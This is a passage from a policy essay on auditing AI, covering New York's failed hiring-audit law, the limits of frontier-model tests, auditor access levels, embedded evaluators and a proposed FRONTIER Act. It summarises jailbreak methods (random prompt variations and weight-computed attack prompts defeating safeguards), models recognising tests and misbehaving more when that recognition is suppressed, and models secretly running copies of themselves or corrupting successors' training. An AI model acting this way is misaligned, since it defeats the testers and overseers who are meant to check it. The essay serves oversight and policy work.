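Those interviews came from *Auditing Work*, a companion study of 16 experts and practitioners by Groves and colleagues (2024). It found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered their own tools exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and software vendors, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the city's rules left auditors to decide how to examine a tool, what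 evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The audits were often poor. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed all 116 that could be found by early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because one audit can contain many ratios. In 83%, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. If all these applicants belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If they resembled the known applicants, which is more realistic, the figure was 28%.

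Some auditors had not used data from real applicants. The law allows "test data" when there is too little real data, and at least one auditor generated scores with a random-number function. Such an audit cannot show how the tool treats women or minorities. Gerchick and colleagues found that breaches of the law explained only a few of the problems, and that an auditor who followed every rule could still produce an incomplete or inaccurate picture.

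In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law. City officials had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the right department.

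The city said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but refused to set up a process for finding offenders without complaints. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells audits under the law and so would benefit from stricter enforcement. They say the law permits the city to look for offenders itself, but Wright and colleagues say it gives the city no power to investigate proactively.

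Local Law 144 failed in several separate ways, and a better standard would have fixed only some of them:

| What went wrong in New York | Kind of failure | How the July FRONTIER Act compares |
|---|---|---|
| The law set no minimum impact ratio | Standard | Developers would set their own limits, unless the Under Secretary's rules did so |
| Auditors could use random or incomplete data | Standard | Auditors would follow "generally accepted" approaches, which barely exist for frontier AI. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments |
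| Employers decided whether the law covered them | Scope | Computing, revenue and spending would decide, which are easier to check |
| Nobody kept a central collection of audits | Enforcement | Developers would publish redacted reports and send copies to officials |
| City staff missed most of the problems | Enforcement | The new office would need experts, but the bill authorises no money to hire them |

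The FRONTIER Act does best on scope, but King points out that a research company could spend far more than $10 billion and still avoid the closest scrutiny because it had no revenue. He suggests putting a developer in the top tier if either its spending or its revenue is high.

### What tests can prove

An auditor who has the data can calculate an impact ratio with simple arithmetic. The dangers of frontier models are harder to measure, and the tests for them vary a lot in quality.

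Tests of a model's hacking ability are among the best. A tester can set up a computer network, ask the model to break in and see whether it succeeds. The test network may have weaker defences than a real one, but the result is clear.

Chemical and biological tests are less direct. A set of questions is cheap and quick to run, but it tests only knowledge, which is just part of what a beginner needs to make a weapon. Trials with people are more realistic, but they take months, and testers have to substitute harmless tasks for the dangerous ones.

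An auditor can assess automated AI research partly from a developer's records. ARI proposes quarterly reports on measures an outsider can check, such as the share of a developer's computing power that AI systems use for research without human direction. The hardest danger to test for is a model that deceives its developer or escapes control, because it may behave differently in the test than elsewhere.

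Results also depend on how hard testers try. In December 2024 the organisation ARC Prize reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a reasoning test, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation. The same month, John Hughes and colleagues showed that persistence could defeat safeguards. They tried up to 10,000 random variations of each harmful request, such as odd capital letters, and eventually got a harmful answer from GPT-4o for 89% of the requests. These models are now old, but the statistics still apply. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-2,000 chance of getting past Quarry's filter, independently of the others. The chances that a tester finds the weakness are:

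200 attempts: 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^200 ≈ 10%

10,000 attempts: 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000 ≈ 99%

Two careful testers could report opposite findings about the same filter, so an auditor who reports that nobody got past it should also state how many attempts the testers made, how skilled they were and which tools they used. The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier to describe its methods and any limits on its work, but leaves that level of detail to the Under Secretary's rules.

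Models can also recognise tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked several models whether each of 1,000 transcripts and prompts came from a test or from ordinary use. The best model did much better than chance, though slightly worse than people. That September, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it might be in a test in about 13% of one set of automated tests. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. A model may therefore behave well partly because it detects a test, and more realistic tests will help only until models learn to recognise those too.

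A test that finds a dangerous ability is more informative to an auditor than one that doesn't. If Quarry 6 breaks into a well-defended network, it clearly has the ability to do so. If it fails, it may still have that ability, because the tester may have given it too little time or the model may have held back. Brundage and colleagues account for this in their first assurance level, where the sample conclusion is only that testers found no evidence of a danger within a stated period. That finding is reasonable, but it is much weaker than a finding that the model is safe.

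### Setting standards now or waiting

The best argument for waiting is that these tests are immature, a point Gillian Hadfield stressed in the Washington Examiner. King thinks technical criteria written into law today would soon be "at best quantitatively misguided". Regulators might even need to focus on something other than the model, such as the products that customers build with it.

A poor standard can also do harm by giving people a false sense of safety. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor working under Local Law 144 marked tools as having "passed" even when the auditor lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Developers could likewise train their models to do well on an official chemistry test without making them any safer.

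ARI replies that without government standards, companies will define safety themselves and can weaken their promises whenever they like. It would have a regulator set minimum standards for every framework and update them on a fixed schedule. Developers would contribute evidence, but the regulator would decide. An assessor could then check whether Quarry's framework met the federal minimum, which is much easier than judging whether the model's benefits outweighed its risks overall.

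New York's experience supports ARI on this point. Groves and colleagues found that auditors, vendors and employers filled the gaps in New York's law in ways that failed to protect applicants, although lawmakers had expected published audits to create a market that gradually improved hiring tools. Waiting for the science would also leave the auditors promised to the White House with little to measure companies against except the companies' own standards.

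ARI's plan would require each new set of standards to protect the public at least as well as the last. The regulator could relax a technical requirement as the science improved, but only if the margin of safety did not shrink. This would prevent backsliding, but officials would need a way to measure the margin. If a required test turned out to be useless, they might struggle to prove that dropping it was safe.

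King's objection to putting technical details in a statute doesn't rule out ARI's proposal to have a regulator set them and keep them up to date. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary do this through the rules for frameworks and assessments. Those rules could start with requirements that don't depend on a perfect test. For example, they could require developers to test a model with and without its safeguards and report how much effort the testers made, and forbid them to raise a limit after seeing the score. Numerical limits could come first for hacking, where the tests are better, and later for deception.

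Published methods would also restrain the government. Before issuing a final emergency order against Quarry, the Commerce Secretary would have to apply any relevant methods the Secretary had published and include the results in the written finding. Without such methods, Quarry would have no agreed test for challenging the order.

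## What the auditor is allowed to see

An auditor with a good standard still needs the evidence to apply it. Suppose an auditor asks Quarry 6, the hypothetical model from the previous section, 500 times for instructions to make a toxic agent, and it refuses every time. The refusals could come from the model itself or from a separate filter that blocks its answers. The difference matters because a thief who copied the model's weights would get the model without the filter. The auditor can't tell which is responsible unless Quarry, the developer, switches the filter off or explains how the system works.

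### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes three main kinds of access. With **black-box** access, auditors can only query the system and read its answers. **White-box** access also lets them inspect the model's inner workings, including its weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further. **Outside-the-box** access covers background information such as documents, code, training data and the company's own test results.

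| Access | A question it can settle | A question it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Does this particular wording get a recipe out of Quarry 6? | Would some other wording work? |
| White-box | Can a thief with the weights remove the model's refusals by training it on a few examples? | Did Quarry's managers know this before the release? |
| Outside-the-box | Did Quarry's own testers find the weakness, and who approved the release anyway? | Does the released model behave as the documents describe? |

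White-box access makes attacks much more efficient. An auditor who can only query the model has to guess which wording might get past a refusal. With access to the weights, the auditor can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the answer and keep those that make a forbidden answer more likely. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a person would be unlikely to think of. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating them on openly available models and then trying them on the closed ones.

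Looking inside a model can also provide some evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who can only query the model can collect examples in which it doesn't, while one who can see its activations can check whether it represents a user as conservative or liberal at all. If it doesn't, it can't adjust its answers to the user's politics. These methods are still imperfect, and researchers have not managed to analyse a whole large model this way.

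Auditors need to be able to query a system even when they have other kinds of access to it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it provides concrete evidence of how a particular system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access.

### What evaluators have received

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which compiles details from developers' documents, reports that outside testers of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had black-box access for "a number of weeks" in early 2024. Some evaluators have since received much more access.

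Government testers have had unusual access to safeguards. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given Britain's AI Security Institute models without their normal refusals and had switched off individual defences so that the institute could attack each layer separately. The institute submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

Private evaluators have often been short of time. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had GPT-5 for about four weeks before its release in August 2025, apparently the longest documented period for a recent model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the evaluator Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. The EU's code of practice says at least 20 business days are appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations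 that METR (2025) contributed to, gives similar guidance for substantially new systems.

METR had half that time with Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic gave it 10 business days of access through an API, which lets outside software query the model, and that the model's reasoning was visible. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

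METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. In a 2025 pilot, METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts and asked questions to get further evidence. In March 2026, METR (2026) received the full report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and assessed whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable. In May, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR still agreed with the claim, but partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

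METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a broader exercise, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text, and shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. None of them could veto the public report, but each could redact its own information, or withdraw without public notice before approving any of that information for publication. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also admitted that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected such decisions.

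The fullest access on record so far was at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews with employees from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

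This access revealed information the public could not otherwise have learned. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, with a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models had been low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

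Readers still have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had negotiated the right to disclose this and to state which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. Without that right, the published version would have looked much better supported than it was.

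### Models that never leave the company

A company can use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. Meanwhile the model may write the company's code, run experiments and help train its successor. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks of losing control of AI may arise during this internal use. For example, a model might run copies of itself without anyone's knowledge, or corrupt the training of the next model.

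Apollo adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the summer's attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on what the company does. If Quarry's monitoring software ignores one group of AI agents, or its staff dismiss the warnings, no test of the model will show that failure. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore includes a study of the developer's internal incidents.

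Several rules and proposals already cover internal use, but to very different degrees:

| Rule or proposal | Status | What it means for a model used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | In force in California; the other two start on 1 January 2027 | Large developers send the state regular summaries of the risks. Officials don't test the model |
| June executive order | In force, but developers can decline | Review comes before a release to outside partners, so a model that never leaves the company can avoid it |
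| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Large developers would send the Under Secretary of Commerce a summary of the risks, normally every three months. Licensed verifiers would also examine the very largest developers' internal use |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill | Developers would have to take part in Energy Department testing from the start of training |

The FRONTIER Act would leave one large gap, because it would require public reports on new models only when a developer makes them available to third parties. Quarry could use Quarry 7 internally for a year without telling the public that it existed. If Quarry were in the bill's lowest tier, it would not have to send the government a summary either, although it would have to report serious incidents.

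### A right to ask for records

Under the House of Representatives text, a very large developer would have to give its verifier "timely access upon request" to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for the work. Refusing could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. The verifier would have to describe any important limits on its access in its report.

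The yearly compliance auditor would have similar rights, but the developer could make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Any such restrictions on the verifier would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information, a limit the compliance clause lacks. An auditor who is not allowed to take notes will struggle to compare six months of test logs, so Congress should probably apply the stricter wording to both.

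The bill's list of what a verifier can see also doesn't mention model weights or versions without safeguards. A verifier could argue that "systems" includes them, and Quarry could reply that ordinary queries are enough to judge its filter. The Under Secretary could settle this by specifying in the rules on assessments what kind of access each test needs.

### Evaluators inside the company

A right to request records works only if the verifier knows what to request. Suppose two Quarry engineers discover in an internal chat that the filter fails in Portuguese, and nobody writes a report. A verifier who asks for all filed test reports will receive a complete set with nothing about Portuguese. Someone who works in the building and can search the company's messages might find the conversation.

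In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei presented the proposal as part of a plan to slow AI development and immediately committed Anthropic to it.

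Anthropic has since given six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can require redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

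OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined project. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developer. METR will examine alignment problems in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

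Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI redact confidential evidence, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say in interviews unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. These terms protect OpenAI from one employee's mistaken remark. But if an employee warned about something that left no written record and OpenAI refused to attest to it, the public would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

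In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed putting embedded evaluators into law. They are one of five elements in an early outline for legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier.

Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent for the September plan, but Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that supervisors are in banks only because the government requires it. A legal duty would answer part of that objection, because a company could not end the arrangement when it became inconvenient. But bank supervisors also work for the authorities, whereas Amodei's evaluators would come from private organisations. Karpf also expects evaluators to leave for better-paid jobs at the companies they work inside, as a regulator's staff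 might. Limiting how long each evaluator stays, as is done with nuclear inspectors, could at least help them remain independent.

### What companies fear, and some remedies

Each additional person with access to a model increases the risk that its weights will be stolen, but auditors can test a model without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues suggest an API that lets auditors run white-box tests while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Alternatively, auditors could build their tests on a mock model, and the developer could then run those tests on the real one. With either method, some calculations could still let an auditor reconstruct the weights from the results. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend a process in which a developer can object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate.

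A secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read, would protect both sides. Quarry would load the weights, the auditor would load secret questions, and both would see only the score. This suits a fixed test but not an investigation, because the auditor can't follow up on a strange answer without seeing it. For an investigation, auditors can work on site in a secure room, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person.

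Auditors who see how Quarry trains its models could pass its trade secrets to a competitor. Financial auditors face the same temptation, but they work under confidentiality agreements, professional rules and the threat of penalties. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be a bigger risk, since AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers.

Anthropic has a stronger version of this argument. It said its redactions to METR's assessment removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. If a training method would speed up every competitor, publishing it could increase the danger the audit is supposed to reduce. That risk is a reason to keep the method from the public, but not from a regulator with secure facilities.

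If Quarry finishes a new model every four months, it has about 87 working days for each one. Twenty days of outside testing at the end would take up almost a quarter of that time. Embedded evaluators could shorten this delay by preparing their tests while the model was still training, but they would still need time to test the finished model because it may behave differently from earlier versions.

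**Dangerous knowledge.** A report that explains exactly how to get a nerve agent recipe out of Quarry 6 would be dangerous. Testers with security clearances can handle the most sensitive material, as some already do for the government. Auditors can disclose the rest in stages. They could immediately give Quarry and the regulator the full details, disclose the weakness publicly after Quarry has fixed it, and never publish the wording that worked.

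Most of these remedies already exist in other industries, so the objections justify conditions on access more than refusing it. Someone outside the company still needs to oversee those conditions, because in the voluntary arrangements the company decides what counts as confidential, although evaluators have won some rights to disclose the consequences of those decisions.

### Researchers without an invitation

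Many people who find flaws in AI models have no agreement with the developer. Developers' terms of service typically ban attempts to bypass safeguards, so a graduate student who tries to get past Quarry's filter may be breaking them. Quarry could close the student's account or threaten a lawsuit, so the student might reasonably keep quiet about any flaws.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy borrowed from software security, where companies often invite outsiders to report flaws and pay some of them for it. The paper recommends a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes at the companies, and a way to pass reports to every developer affected, since the same trick often works on several models. The programmes would include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good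 faith and follow published rules.

Companies worry that criminals would claim to be researchers, but rules of conduct make that claim easier to check. Quarry could protect only people who report a flaw promptly, leave other users' data alone and don't publish dangerous details before a fix. An earlier paper by Longpre and colleagues, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), also suggested that trusted outside bodies such as universities could vouch for researchers, so that a company wouldn't have to choose which of its critics to admit.

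A company's promise protects only people who test that company's products, and the company can withdraw it. Congress could extend the protection to people who test any company's products. The FRONTIER Act has a clause that would let members of the public report serious incidents confidentially, but that clause doesn't protect them from being sued over how they found the problem. Even with full protection, outsiders would have only black-box access to closed models, and no access to a model that Quarry did not release.

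### Who reads the full report

The House text would treat the two kinds of report differently:

| Reader | Yearly compliance audit | Licensed verifier's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Full | Full |
| Under Secretary of Commerce | Full, if the developer redacts the public version | Full, at the same time as the developer |
| US attorney general | Redacted | Redacted at first; full on request, with supporting materials |
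| State attorneys general who have opted in | Redacted | Redacted; the bill is unclear about whether they can also get the full version |
| The public | Summary and redacted copy | Summary and redacted copy |

The Under Secretary's access to the compliance audit is less certain than the table suggests. One clause requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions, while another mentions only the redacted version. The attorney general, who would sue Quarry for breaking its framework, would see only the redacted version, even though a compliance audit is the document most likely to show the violation. The Under Secretary might pass on the full version, but otherwise the attorney general could demand it in court only after deciding to sue.

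Developers could redact the public versions for reasons such as protecting trade secrets, security and public safety, but would have to describe and justify what they removed. If federal or participating state officials thought a developer had hidden too much of a verifier's report, they could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions within 30 days. Journalists and researchers could not ask for a review. They also could not get the full report through a freedom of information request, because the bill exempts it.

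In one respect, today's voluntary agreements are better for readers than the bill would be, because METR and Apollo can both explain how redactions affect their conclusions. Under the bill, the public version would include a description of each redaction and the reason for it, but the verifier would have no express right to say that its best evidence had been redacted.
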